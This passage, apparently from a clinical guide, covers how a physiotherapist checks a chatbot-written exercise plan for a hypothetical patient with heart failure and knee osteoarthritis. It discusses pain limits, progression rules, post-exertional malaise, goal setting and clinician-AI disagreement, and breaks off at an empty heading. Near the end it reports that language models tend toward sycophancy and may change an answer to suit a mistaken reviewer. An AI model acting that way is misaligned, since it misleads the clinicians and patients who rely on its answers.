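Exercise for an arthritic knee often hurts a little, and a patient who stops at the first twinge may never do enough to benefit. Ageberg, Link and Roos (2010), in *Feasibility of neuromuscular training in patients with severe hip or knee OA*, used a rule that later trials have adopted. Under this rule, pain of 0 to 2 out of 10 is safe, pain up to 5 is acceptable, and pain above 5 is high risk. If pain has not returned to its usual level by the day after training, the physiotherapist makes the next session easier.

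They tried the rule on 76 people who were waiting for a hip or knee replacement. Pain stayed at 5 or below after 93.8% of sessions, and nobody stopped training because the exercise had made the joint worse. Still, 17 patients went above 5 at least once, including 12 of the 38 with knee osteoarthritis. The invented patient therefore has perhaps a one-in-three chance of at least one session with pain above 5, even in a well-run programme.

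In Bryld and colleagues' trial, which used the same limits, average pain before a session fell from 3.18 to 2.13 over 12 weeks while the weights got heavier. Neither analysis had a comparison group, and some patients in Bryld's trial dropped out because of pain, which would lower the average. The results show that many people can train within these limits, but not that 5 is a better cut-off than 4.

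Other researchers set different pain limits. Suppose the invented patient's knee pain rises from 2 to 5. Ageberg and colleagues would accept that if it settled by the next day. Under the trial protocol *High-speed resistance training and balance training for people with knee osteoarthritis*, a three-point rise from 2 counts as a substantial increase, which can trigger the stopping rule. Under another protocol, *Intermittent blood flow restriction with low-load resistance training for older adults*, staff would already have cut the load by 20% when her pain passed 2. *Painful considerations in exercise-management for rotator cuff related shoulder pain* found that some shoulder trials set the limit at 3, 4 or 5, while others left it to the patient.

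The exact number is therefore a convention. The reviewer should choose one rule, write it into the plan and keep to it, so that the patient's scores can be compared from week to week. Asking about painkillers also helps, because a tablet taken before cycling can lower a pain score from 6 to 4.

If the patient has chest pain or any other warning sign that calls for a medical assessment before exercise, she should stop the session and get medical help, whatever her pain score. She should not restart the programme until someone has assessed her. If she has sharp knee pain that she scores above 5, she should stop that exercise but may be able to continue with another.

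### Rewriting the progression

The AI plan raises her weekly exercise from 60 minutes to 200 in three steps. If each step were the same size, the weekly increase would be:

(200 ÷ 60)^(1/3) − 1 = 0.49, or about 49%

That would take her from 60 minutes to roughly 90, then 134, then 200. Both the number and length of sessions go up, so if her knee flared up, nobody could tell which change caused it.

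A steep rise in exercise doesn't prove that a plan is dangerous. In *Evaluation of AI-generated exercise prescriptions for diverse cardiac conditions in rehabilitation*, the DeepSeek programme for a patient with a weakened heart muscle started with bouts of 10 to 15 minutes and reached 30 minutes within 30 days, and two specialists gave it full marks for safety. The trials of pain limits don't establish a safe weekly percentage increase either. The bigger fault in the invented patient's plan is that the increases happen on schedule even if her knee is swollen. He and colleagues similarly describe AI plans in general as often static, with no way to adjust the dose to the user's feedback.

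The reviewer could keep the first week and replace the rest with this rule:

- **Progress** if she completes every session in the week at an effort of 13 or below, and her knee pain stays at 5 or below and is back to usual the next day. Add five minutes to each session. After a week of 30-minute sessions, add a day and go back to 25 minutes, until she is cycling five days a week. Then build up to 40 minutes.
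- **Hold** the dose for another week if any session feels harder than 13, or if she misses one because she is tired.
- **Reduce** to the previous step if knee pain goes above 5 or has not settled by the next day. If this happens in the first week, cut the sessions to 15 minutes.
- **Stop** and arrange a medical assessment if she has any of the warning signs, including rapid weight gain or new leg swelling.

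The pain limits come from Ageberg and colleagues, and the effort limit comes from the cardiac guidelines. The five-minute step is a judgement, and another reviewer might reasonably choose three minutes or ten.

If every week goes well, she reaches 200 minutes in week nine, and no step adds more than 25%. Her first month might look like this:

| Week | Dose | Response | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
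| 1 | 3 × 20 minutes (60) | Effort 12; knee pain 4, back to 2 the next day | Progress |
| 2 | 3 × 25 minutes (75) | Knee pain 5, still 4 the next day | Reduce |
| 3 | 3 × 20 minutes (60) | Effort 11; knee pain 3, back to 2 the next day | Progress |
| 4 | 3 × 25 minutes (75) | Effort 12; knee pain 4, back to 2 the next day | Progress |

In week four she is doing 75 minutes instead of the 200 in the AI plan. A chatbot could apply the same rule if she reported her scores each week, but it would not account for a swollen knee she forgot to mention.

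### Post-exertional malaise

The next-day check fails for people with post-exertional malaise, a worsening of symptoms after effort that often begins a day or two later and can last for days or weeks. It is a central feature of ME/CFS (myalgic encephalomyelitis/chronic fatigue syndrome), and some people with long COVID have it too. Someone who exercises on Monday may feel fine on Tuesday, pass the check, do more on Wednesday and be unable to get out of bed on Thursday. If the plan uses fixed increases, Friday's session would still be longer.

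NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, changed its advice on exercise for people with ME/CFS in 2021. Clinicians should not offer these patients graded exercise therapy, according to the recommendations reproduced by Pulse, a magazine for family doctors. NICE defines this therapy as finding a baseline of achievable activity and then making fixed increases in the time spent active. Clinicians also should not offer general exercise programmes designed for healthy people or people with other illnesses, which rules out much of what a chatbot is likely to suggest. Patients should exercise only within a programme overseen by a specialist ME/CFS team.

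Under such a programme, as GPnotebook summarises it, the patient keeps activity steady for a period before trying to increase it, then adjusts it up or down within their energy limits. They also have a plan for flare-ups.

The patient charity 25% ME Group welcomed the change in its *Press Release New NICE Guidelines on ME* (2021), saying that many people with ME had reported serious harm from graded exercise and that NICE had found the evidence for the therapy was of poor quality. *Anomalies in the review process and interpretation of the evidence* disputes how NICE handled that evidence and calls the new advice a U-turn from the 2007 guideline. Alastair Miller, a consultant physician quoted in The Independent, objected that most clinics had never used fixed increases and had always tailored activity to the patient. According to Technology Networks' *Health body scraps graded exercise therapy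 recommendation for ME/CFS*, NICE said that people understood the term "graded exercise therapy" in different ways, so the guideline defined it.

The two sides still disagree about whether patients should gently push their limits, as Miller wanted, or stay within them. But Miller was defending tailored increases, so his argument doesn't support a timetable that a model wrote before the patient's first session. On either view, the AI plan's increase from 60 to 200 minutes would be wrong for someone with post-exertional malaise.

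NICE wrote its guideline for ME/CFS, not long COVID. The 25% ME Group, an advocacy group, says that many people with long COVID and post-exertional malaise also got worse with graded exercise. This is testimony, not a trial result, but it is enough to justify caution.

Before approving any increase in exercise, the reviewer should ask whether ordinary activity ever makes the patient feel much worse a day or two later, and how long that lasts. If the answer suggests post-exertional malaise, the reviewer should set the AI plan aside and refer the patient to a specialist team. For a patient with heart failure, new exhaustion after exercise also needs a medical assessment, because the heart may be the cause.

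### When the dose is too low

A plan that is too easy also doesn't fit the patient, and the problem is harder to notice because the exercises don't cause pain or complaints. The patient spends months on them for little benefit.

*Exercise intensity prescription in cardiovascular rehabilitation* cites an analysis of 51 trials in 7,553 people with coronary disease or heart failure. The average gain in peak oxygen uptake was 1.0 ml/kg/min larger for each 10% increase in exercise intensity, but the trials being compared also differed in other ways. A larger analysis in the same review found gains of 4.1 ml/kg/min with moderate exercise and 5.5 with vigorous exercise. According to the review, such differences may not matter clinically. The invented patient doesn't need to train hard, but pedalling at a heart rate of 65 beats a minute, seven above her resting rate, would probably do little for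 her fitness.

Her knee also needs enough exercise. The Danish programme *Good Life with osteoArthritis in Denmark (GLA:D™)* gives people with osteoarthritis two supervised 60-minute exercise sessions a week for six weeks. A plan with five minutes of leg raises after cycling falls far short of that.

Balance training has to be challenging to be effective. *Automatic multi-IMU-based deep learning evaluation of intensity during static standing balance training* (Jabri, Hauth and colleagues, 2025) cites a recommendation that older adults do at least two hours a week of moderately or highly challenging balance exercise. Standing with feet apart while holding the kitchen counter is safe, but it doesn't challenge most people.

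The reviewer can catch underdosing by adding a lower limit to the progression rule. If the invented patient rates her effort below 11 for two weeks and her knee is no worse, she should pedal harder, within her heart-rate range, before adding minutes. If her walking distance and chair rises have not improved after six weeks, the dose may be too low even if every session went smoothly.

### What sensors and video add

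A balance exercise has no equivalent of a target heart rate. Therapists usually judge its difficulty by watching the patient, which they can't do when the patient practises at home. Jabri and colleagues, at the University of Michigan, tested whether a model could estimate the therapist's judgement from movement sensor data.

Forty-seven people, some with balance disorders, did standing exercises for 30 seconds at a time while wearing 13 sensors. Forty-two physical therapists watched videos of the exercises and rated each attempt from 1 (steady) to 5 (unable to hold the position). The researchers trained the model to predict the therapists' average rating, then tested it on people whose data they had not used to train it.

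University of Michigan's *AI supports home-based balance training* (2025) reports that the model was nearly 90% accurate, counting a prediction as accurate if it was within one point of the therapists' rating. HealthDay (2026) changed this to say that the AI agreed with therapists 90% of the time. The 90% figure is not in the paper. When the researchers rounded the predictions to whole numbers, 64% matched the therapists' ratings exactly. Fewer than ten missed by more than one point, which on a plain reading would put at least 97% within a point, so it is unclear where the 90% came from.

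On this scale, a 3 means moderate sway that calls for close supervision, and a 4 means the person needs physical help or has to take a step to stay upright. If a model gives a 3 to an attempt that should be a 4, someone who needs another person within reach could be left to practise alone.

The model compared well with individual therapists. Its typical error (the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large errors) was 0.66 points, against 0.74 for a single therapist and 0.93 for the exercisers' own ratings. The comparison slightly favours the model, because the researchers measured each therapist against the average of the other therapists' ratings, which included fewer opinions. Four sensors, on the thighs and the upper and lower back, worked about as well as 13.

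These results cover standing still, not walking, stepping or cycling. The study excluded anyone seriously injured by a fall in the past year and anyone who couldn't walk a block without a cane or walker, so it left out many of the people at greatest risk. It did not test whether patients who trained with the model's ratings improved or fell less. Xun Huan, one of the researchers, says such systems need validation on real-world data and oversight by a therapist.

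Patients tend to underestimate how hard an exercise is for them. Ferris, Zwier and colleagues (2023) found in *Differences between physical therapist ratings, self-ratings, and posturographic measures* that ten people with balance concerns rated exercises 0.3 to 0.4 points easier than therapists did. The reviewer should therefore watch a patient do the exercise even if she says she felt steady.

Video can help, but a phone on a shelf shows much less than the three camera angles therapists had in both studies. Ferris and colleagues cite a survey in which 92% of therapists said technology limited their view of patients' bodies in remote sessions. The reviewer could ask the invented patient for one clip from the front and one from the side, with her feet visible and a sturdy support within reach.

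Sensors and video can't show how much the patient's knee hurts, whether she is afraid of falling, or that she took two painkillers beforehand. A clip of a good session on Monday won't show that she spent Tuesday on the sofa. The reviewer has to ask her about these things, and examine the knee in person if she says it has swollen.

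## Checking the plan against the patient's goals and circumstances

With the new progression rule, the cycling programme is safe for the invented patient's heart and gentle enough for her knee, but it isn't aimed at her goals. She wants to walk 600 metres to the shops and to get up from the floor after playing with her grandchild. The AI plan aims at weight loss, and every session is on an exercise bike.

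A plan that assumes this patient wants to lose weight could leave her unable to do either of the things she wants to do. Weight loss is a reasonable guess for someone you know nothing about. It was the most common goal (46%) in *Goal Setting and Attainment in a Randomised Controlled Trial*, a study of people with kidney or liver disease, and 11 of the 18 people who tried the planning chatbot in Shin, Hsieh and Kim's *PlanFitting* (2023) named it as a goal.

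### Finding out what the patient wants

If the reviewer only asks the patient for her goals, she may say "get fitter". *Setting meaningful goals in rehabilitation* describes a tool that starts with the patient's beliefs and what matters to them before moving to a goal for rehabilitation. In one example, a person wants to stay important to others and keep up creative hobbies, and needs to be physically steadier to do so.

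Asking why the shops matter could change the plan. If she goes there to meet a friend, a lift would give her part of what she wants straight away. If she wants to stop relying on her daughter for shopping, she also has to walk home with a bag. The round trip is 1,200 metres, which takes 25 minutes at her training pace of 48 metres a minute.

The reviewer and patient then choose the plan together, a process called shared decision-making. The reviewer explains the options and what each is likely to achieve, and the patient explains what she values and what she will put up with. The CSP wants AI to support this process, not override it. The Portuguese Physiotherapists' Association's *The Order approves a report on the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists goal-setting among the tasks in which technology cannot replace the physiotherapist. A chatbot might still help a patient put a goal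 into words before the appointment.

### Matching each exercise to a goal

Suppose the AI plan also includes abdominal crunches and a weekly weigh-in. The reviewer can ask which of the patient's goals each part of the plan serves.

| Part of the plan | What it does for her | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling three days a week | Builds fitness for the walk without loading the knee much | Keep on two days |
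| Build-up to five 40-minute rides | Adds fitness, but no practice at walking | Use the extra days for walking |
| Abdominal crunches | Little for either goal | Remove |
| Weekly weigh-in | Nothing for either goal, but rapid gain is one of her warning signs | Keep, as often as her heart team advises |
| Walking (missing) | Practises the first goal directly | Add on one day |
| Leg strength and getting up from the floor (missing) | Practises the second goal directly | Add on two days |

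The weigh-in shows why the reviewer shouldn't delete everything that serves no goal. Some parts of a plan are there for safety.

She can walk about 300 metres before she has to sit down, so her walking day could start with four five-minute walks of about 240 metres each, with a seated rest between them. To practise getting up from the floor, she could begin by standing up from a raised chair, then move on to getting up through a half-kneeling position with one hand on a sturdy seat and a cushion under her knee. The reviewer should be there the first time, and the patient should breathe out as she rises. It makes sense to add the walking first and the strength work a week later, so that she takes on one new thing at a time.

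Some evidence supports practising the task itself. In *Efficacy of goal-directed rehabilitation on functional recovery in patients with cerebral infarction*, stroke patients whose rehabilitation centred on their goals made larger gains in balance, walking distance and walking speed. But the study did not isolate the effect of task practice, and stroke patients differ from someone with heart failure and a sore knee.

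### A five-level scale for the walk

Goal Attainment Scaling, developed in the 1960s for mental health services, turns a personal goal into a score. As Turner-Stokes explains in *Goal Attainment Scaling (GAS) in Rehabilitation*, the clinician and patient agree before treatment what result they expect, and that result scores 0. Better results score +1 or +2, and worse ones −1 or −2. The patient usually starts at −1, which leaves room for her to get worse, or at −2 if she is already as bad as she could be.

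The scale below measures how far the invented patient can walk outdoors before she has to sit down, 12 weeks from now.

| Score | Distance | In practice |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | Under 300 metres | Worse than now |
| −1 | 300 to 599 metres | Where she starts |
| 0 | 600 to 899 metres | Reaches the shops and gets a lift home |
| +1 | 900 to 1,199 metres | Reaches the shops and walks at least halfway back |
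| +2 | 1,200 metres or more | Walks there and back |

The levels are concrete, observable and roughly equal steps apart, as *Exploring Goal Attainment Scaling Among Occupational Therapy Students* advises. Zero should be the most probable result, which the reviewer estimates using clinical judgement. If the reviewer thinks 450 metres is more likely than reaching the shops, 450 metres becomes 0 and reaching the shops moves up to +1.

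Turner-Stokes uses the top of the scale for hopes that the clinician considers unrealistic. For example, a patient may want active use of an affected hand when the likely result is using it as a prop. The clinician then sets use as a prop at 0 and active use at +2, so the scale still includes the patient's hope.

A formula can combine several goals into one score. If *n* goals count equally, it is:

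score = 50 + 10 × (sum of the levels) ÷ √(0.7*n* + 0.3*n*²)

With two goals, the square root is about 1.61. If the invented patient starts at −1 on both, her score is 50 − 20 ÷ 1.61, or about 38. If she finishes at +1 for the walk and 0 for the floor, her score is about 56. For one patient, the score adds little to the levels themselves, but if a clinician's average over many patients is well above 50, it suggests that the goals were too easy, and if it is well below 50, that they were too ambitious.

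*Feasibility, reliability and validity of a modified approach to goal attainment scaling* lists the main criticisms of the method, including subjective scoring, goals that are too easy or too hard, and unequal steps between levels. Another weakness of the walking scale is that she scores −1 whether she stays at 300 metres or improves to 580. Turner-Stokes (2009) offers a version in plain words that separates "partially achieved" from "no change" and avoids negative numbers, which clinicians worry may discourage patients.

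### Whether goal setting works

Ley and Putz (2024) report in *Efficacy of interventions and techniques on adherence to physiotherapy in adults* that non-adherence to physiotherapy can reach 70%, particularly when patients exercise at home unsupervised. Their overview, which covers 19 reviews and 205 trials, rates the evidence that goal setting helps as low and partly inconsistent. One of the reviews pooled nine trials with 369 patients and found that goal setting raised engagement in rehabilitation by 0.30 standard deviations, a small effect. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.07 to 0.66, so the true effect could be zero. The same review found a large gain in patients' confidence in their own abilities, but from only three trials with 108 people.

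Ley and Putz found better evidence for supervision and for booster sessions, in which the physiotherapist follows up after the main programme. A reviewer who has time for either a longer talk about goals or a follow-up appointment should probably choose the follow-up.

Who sets the goal may matter. One review in the overview found that programmes with patient-led goals were more often effective than those with therapist-led goals, though only five of the 26 programmes that set behavioural goals let patients lead. In *Patient Involvement in the Rehabilitation Process Is Associated with Improvement in Function*, people who helped formulate their goals had 2.79 times the odds of reaching them (95% confidence interval 1.60 to 4.87). That study was observational, and patients who were already doing well may have found it easier to help set goals.

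Explaining how an exercise helps with a patient's goal takes little time. In *Goal-setting improves movement accuracy during unsupervised training in stroke patients*, therapists spent about 15 minutes on it. One patient who wanted to drive again agreed to a goal of turning a steering wheel 12 to 13 degrees with the left hand by November, and the therapist explained how the training movements would help. The invented patient could similarly be told that rising from a chair trains the leg muscles she needs to get up off the floor.

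### Circumstances the request leaves out

The invented patient has only cycled on the clinic's bike. She can't follow most of the AI plan unless she can afford a bike or a gym membership. The plan also schedules a ride on Tuesdays, when she looks after her grandchild. The reviewer could move the ride to Wednesday and have her practice getting up from the floor while she plays with the child on Tuesday.

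She might also be afraid of walking because she believes each step wears her knee away. To find out, the reviewer could ask what she thinks is happening in her knee when it hurts. If fear is the problem, short walks within the agreed pain limits may reassure her more than an explanation would.

A patient may want a women-only class or need to move sessions during a religious fast. Someone with poor sight can't follow a video-only plan, and a wheelchair user needs aerobic exercise for the arms. The College of Physiotherapists of Ontario tells physiotherapists to be cautious when an AI recommendation does not reflect a patient's cultural, functional or social context.

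These answers go out of date. *Physical activity and exercise for the management of chronic low back pain* points out that barriers differ between people and can change before, during and after exercise. A patient may struggle to find time on Monday and be put off by pain on Wednesday, so the reviewer needs to ask again at each review.

Written backup plans can deal with predictable problems. A patient might write, "If it rains, I will walk indoors at the shopping centre. If my grandchild is ill, I will do the chair exercises during her nap."

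### Systems that plan through conversation

Shin and colleagues' GPT-4 chatbot asks for the user's goals, available times and likely obstacles. It suggests exercises from a list of 112, then writes a weekly plan of if-then statements with a fallback for each obstacle. Users rated the plans 6.0 out of 7 for fitting their lives. Three physiotherapists rated the plans 5.67 for frequency but only 4.28 for intensity.

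The 18 users planned their exercise in a single session of about an hour and imagined how the following week had gone, so the study didn't test whether anyone would follow the plans. The design would also suit the invented patient poorly, because it aims for at least 150 minutes of exercise a week and she starts with 60. When one user reported a diagnosis of peripheral oedema (swelling, usually in the legs), the system listed it as a potential obstacle alongside a preference for exercising indoors, but new leg swelling would be a warning sign in the invented patient.

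*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer test, in which 54 people were randomly assigned to use an activity app with or without an AI coach for four weeks. The coach used a counselling style called motivational interviewing to draw out people's own reasons for being active. Its users got more varied and personal plans, enjoyed exercise more and were kinder to themselves about missed goals. Both groups became more active, and the coached group showed no clear advantage, although the study was not designed to detect one. Conversation may therefore make a plan fit someone's life better without getting them to exercise more, at least in the first month.

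General chatbots seldom start such a conversation. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models can often recognise an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but rarely ask for clarification when asked to answer it. With retrieved background material, the models answered more accurately but asked for clarification less often. If the same holds for exercise advice, connecting a chatbot to the patient's record could make it less likely to ask about her goals.

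Users don't always know which facts to volunteer. *What's Up, Doc?* (2025) describes a person who asked how to lower a laboratory value and only later mentioned that a clinician had said it was genetic and not something they could act on. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) proposes identifying the missing fact and asking for it before the model answers. The approach worked in controlled tests on two health tasks, but its developers have not yet tried it with real users.

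Until such systems are common, whoever writes the request can tell the model to ask about goals, equipment, money, time and worries before planning. Patients may not mind the delay. In *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), lay people valued a chatbot that asked for context first, even when the answer came several turns later.

### When the patient brings a chatbot's plan

The invented patient might generate the cycling plan herself and arrive with a printout. The College of Physiotherapists of Ontario advises physiotherapists to work respectfully with patients who have used AI, listen to how those patients understand their condition, and explain what a hands-on assessment adds.

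The reviewer could start by asking the patient what she likes about the plan. She may say that it has dates, or that she can cycle in front of the television. The reviewer needs to know these things about her anyway. They can then mark up the printout together, keeping what works and writing a reason beside each change. A specific reason, such as "Your test showed that your heart rate peaks at 112, so 125 is out of reach", is more useful to her than a general warning that chatbots get things wrong.

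A patient can stop working with a reviewer who dismisses the plan. Shin and colleagues interviewed eight people who had worked with human exercise planners. One told her planner about a trip in advance, and the planner told her to keep exercising while travelling. Another stopped planning with a personal trainer after they disagreed about which exercises to do.

If she still prefers her own version after hearing the reasons, the reviewer should work out what is wrong with it. A bike-only plan at a safe heart rate would serve her goals poorly but would probably not harm her. She is entitled to choose it. The reviewer can suggest adding one short walk a week and agree to measure her walking distance again after six weeks. If it hasn't improved, she will have her own reason to reconsider.

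### Unwise goals and unsafe plans

Suppose she wants to finish a 10-kilometre charity walk in three months. The reviewer may think this unwise for someone who can walk only 300 metres, but training would start with the same short walks and need not exceed any of her limits. The main risk is disappointment. In *Adapting and Implementing a Blended Collaborative Care Intervention for Older Adults*, some patients were frustrated by goals they could not reach within three months. Another was grateful that her care manager had told her to start by cycling around the house five times. The reviewer could support the charity walk as a long-term hope and make walking to the shops the target for the first 12 weeks.

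If she instead wants to keep the heart-rate target of 125 because it "burns more fat", her goal of losing weight may still be sensible. The problem is the exercise intensity, so the reviewer should lower it and keep the goal.

To judge whether the plan is unsafe, the reviewer can imagine the patient following it exactly. If that would break a limit set by her diagnosis or her tolerance, the plan is unsafe whatever her goals are. She can decide for herself whether to follow a plan that would only be slow, dull or disappointing.

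Kneeling to play may leave her knee pain at 5 out of 10 for the evening, and she may decide that an hour with her grandchild is worth it. The reviewer can accept that, because the pain is within the agreed limit and she knows what she is choosing. But the reviewer does not have to prescribe a risk just because she is willing to take it. If she insists on 125, the reviewer should decline to issue that plan, offer the version at 80 to 90, and tell her which symptoms mean she must stop. The reviewer should also keep seeing her, because if she feels dismissed, she may not call when she gets chest pain.

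## Deciding whether to accept, change or reject the plan

The hypothetical patient's plan failed all three checks because it sets a target heart rate above her measured peak, builds up too fast for her knee, and aims at weight loss, which she did not ask for. The reviewer must now decide what to issue, and how much weight to give an AI's recommendation when it differs from their own.

### Accept, change, reject or wait

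A reviewer can accept a plan if it stays within the limits set by the diagnosis, starts at a level the patient can tolerate and serves her goals. It does not have to match what the reviewer would have written, since clinicians vary widely in what they prescribe for the same patient.

If the faults are easy to locate, the reviewer can change those parts and keep the rest. They should then reread the whole plan, because changing one part can cause a problem in another. For example, swapping a bike ride for a walk puts more load on the knee, even if the week looks no harder in the written plan.

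Rejection makes sense when the plan is based on the wrong facts. A programme for stable heart failure is no use to someone who left hospital last week, and a reviewer who edits it line by line may leave something dangerous in it. Rejection also makes sense when the reviewer can't see what the software relied on and has no other way to check the result.

Sometimes the reviewer needs to wait. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) lists several responses between following an AI and overruling it, such as gathering more evidence, repeating a test, adjusting a dose or referring the patient to another specialist. In its hypothetical case, a 75-year-old with a history of bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. The AI recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor would rather monitor the patient without drugs. After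 considering the recommendation, the doctor might settle on a short course. Waiting is usually easier with exercise than with a blood clot, because a patient without warning signs can often keep up her usual walking.

### Letting the clinician's judgement prevail

Many guidelines leave the final decision to the clinician. The clinician has met the patient and is responsible for the result, and can stop some AI errors before they reach patients. Pozzi and colleagues cite the European Union's AI Act, the World Health Organization and the American Medical Association, all of which call for people to be able to override AI. The Australian Physiotherapy Association says that the physiotherapist's judgement prevails where a tool's reliability is in doubt.

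However, a clinician who can override the software is not always right to do so. Pozzi and colleagues object that the guidelines rarely say when overriding is appropriate, so a clinician who simply dislikes algorithms could reject good advice. Their example is from Alton Towers, a British theme park, where a person overruled a rollercoaster's computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They know of few documented cases of this kind with medical AI, and they think researchers have neglected the question. In exercise advice, the equivalent would be a physiotherapist who dismisses a recommendation to refer a patient with chest tightness.

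### Asking a second clinician

*Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement* (Kempt and Nagel, 2021) proposes a "rule of disagreement", under which a second doctor must give an opinion if an AI's diagnosis contradicts the first doctor's. The rule requires nothing more if the AI agrees.

Kempt and Nagel start their argument with two doctors who disagree. Both are experts looking at the same evidence, so each has reason to become less confident, and they can settle the matter by exchanging reasons. A diagnostic AI can't do this, because it finds patterns in data and doesn't respond to reasons. The doctor could adjust its settings until the answer looked sensible, but that would only confirm the doctor's own view. The doctor therefore can't verify the AI's answer or properly explain why it is wrong, but is still responsible for the decision. Kempt and Nagel compare this to a colleague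 who gives a conflicting diagnosis and dies before anyone can discuss it. They would not let the first doctor simply adopt that diagnosis, however good the colleague's record.

Language models have weakened one step of this argument. Zohny (2025), in *Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, points to AMIE, a Google system that gives step-by-step reasoning and cites clinical guidelines. A reviewer can also argue with a chatbot, which will probably recalculate the range if told that the patient's heart rate peaked at 112. But language models tend to agree with the user. Sortino, Trovato and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Artificial Intelligence and Professional Expertise in Adapted Physical Activity*, consider this tendency, known as sycophancy, a particular problem in programmes for patients. A chatbot might revise its answer just as easily for a mistaken reviewer,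 so a revised answer is weak evidence that the reviewer was right.

Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, criticize the other half of the rule. They argue that agreement also needs justifying, because a doctor and an AI can reach the same conclusion for different reasons, or by coincidence, and both can be wrong. If agreement needs as much justification as disagreement, the rule would require a second doctor every time, and the AI would slow diagnosis instead of speeding it up.

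The rule also assumes that the doctor reaches a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, a blog post on the same work, Kempt and Nagel (2021) warn that a doctor who sees the AI's proposal first could work backwards to fit it. Reviewers usually see an AI-generated exercise plan before forming their own view. A reviewer who wants to judge the plan independently should write down a starting dose and the main limits before opening it.

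### Following the more accurate model

If a model has proved more accurate than clinicians, a clinician who overrules it will usually make things worse. Pozzi and colleagues quote the philosophers Bjerring and Busch, who hold that a practitioner with access to a superior AI ought, as a matter of knowledge, to follow its recommendation. Bjerring and Busch are uneasy about this because they think it conflicts with patient-centred medicine. They accept that practical know-how can sometimes excuse a clinician for departing from the recommendation, but the clinician has to justify doing so.

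Suppose a model and a clinician each judge whether exercise plans are safe to start. The model judges 90 plans in 100 correctly, the clinician judges 80 correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 72 | 18 |
| Model wrong | 8 | 2 |

The clinician and the model disagree on 26 plans, and the model is right about 18 of those. A clinician would get 90 plans right by always following the model, compared with 80 by always following their own view.

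Under the rule of disagreement, a second clinician decides the 26 disputed plans. If the second clinician is also right 80% of the time, and makes different mistakes from the first, the total rises to about 93. This is the best result of the three, though it requires 26 consultations. But colleagues with the same training often make the same mistakes. If the second clinician gets fewer than 18 of the disputed plans right, following the model would have been better.

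The example also shows how much work it could take to address Jongsma and Sand's objection. The clinician and the model agree on 74 plans and are both wrong about two of them. Having a second clinician review all 74 would be a lot of work just to look for two errors. It would take less work for the reviewer to note an independent reason for each acceptance, such as a trial session that went well.

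All of this depends on somebody knowing which plans were safe. A later test can often show whether a diagnosis was right, but exercise plans seldom have a single right answer, and experts who score them may hardly agree on which are better. It is therefore not yet clear what it would mean for a model to be more accurate than a physiotherapist at writing them.

### Microsoft's diagnostic results

The most striking recent evidence for following the model comes from diagnosis. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-DxO system got 83% of very hard simulated cases right, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. The 304 cases all came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 emergency cases, the system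 scored 80.3% and the physicians 46.8%. The system began with a short description of the patient, then asked questions and chose tests.

Most of the Microsoft system's diagnostic ability came from the underlying language model. UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* reports that GPT-5 alone, with a short prompt, got 78.9% of the hard cases right. Patients and physiotherapists use the same kind of model to write exercise plans. If such a model suggests that a patient's knee pain has a cause the reviewer has not considered, the reviewer should look into it.

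The results still don't show that a reviewer should follow an AI's exercise plan. The study scored whether the diagnosis was correct but, as Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* points out, did not assess the safety of treatment or what later happened to patients. A reviewer who knows that a patient has heart failure and knee osteoarthritis still doesn't know whether she should cycle for 20 minutes or 40.

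The simulation also left out much of what a physiotherapist contributes. All the exchanges were in writing, so nobody could watch the patient get out of a chair or feel whether her knee was swollen. When the case file did not contain an answer, software could generate an invented one. The doctors were generalists working alone, although specialists or teams normally handle such difficult cases. Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital, which should be a better guide to diagnosis in practice but will not test exercise plans either.

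### Trusting a model without an explanation

A clinician who follows a more accurate model may have no idea how it reached its answer. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, argue that this need not matter. On their view, known as computational reliabilism, a doctor is justified in believing a result if it comes from a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time. They list four signs of such a process:

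- The developers have checked its output against known solutions and real data.
- Its results do not depend on quirks of the model.
- It has a record of success in earlier uses.
- Experts have judged it sound.

They doubt that explanations can do the same job. Nobody can fully follow how a program that explains a black box works either, so its explanation needs its own guarantee. Doctors already take responsibility for using MRI scanners that they could not explain in detail.

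Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, reply that opaque advice can hide value judgements. A recommendation for chemotherapy might rest on an assumption about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, which neither doctor nor patient could identify and question. They also worry that people trust algorithms too readily, and that a reliable system can become unreliable. In their example, an algorithm learns that people living near a toxic factory tend to have serious cancers. The factory closes and the risk falls, but the algorithm keeps overestimating how serious cancers from that area are, and some patients have unnecessary surgery. Véliz and colleagues think only randomised trials would reveal such overtreatment. Excess caution in an exercise plan is similarly hard to notice.

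The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Durán and Jongsma accept that a doctor can be justified in believing a result without being justified in acting on it. In their example, an algorithm detects a raised risk of infection in a premature baby. Two doctors both believe the result and put safety first, but one gives antibiotics at once and the other waits for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects.

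Reliability could therefore justify trusting part of an exercise plan without an explanation, but chatbots have not yet been shown to be reliable enough. Most studies had experts or other models rate the plans and did not follow patients. A chatbot can also give different exercise doses in response to the same request, and after an update it may no longer be the same system that researchers tested.

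A physiotherapist can't fix this alone. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, argue that judging reliability means considering the people who use the system and what is at stake, and that institutions usually need to share the work. Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, want clinicians to have information on how reliable each piece of advice is. For the invented patient, a note that the developer had tested the tool on very few people taking beta-blockers would be more useful than a paragraph explaining the choice of 125.

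### How clinicians do with AI

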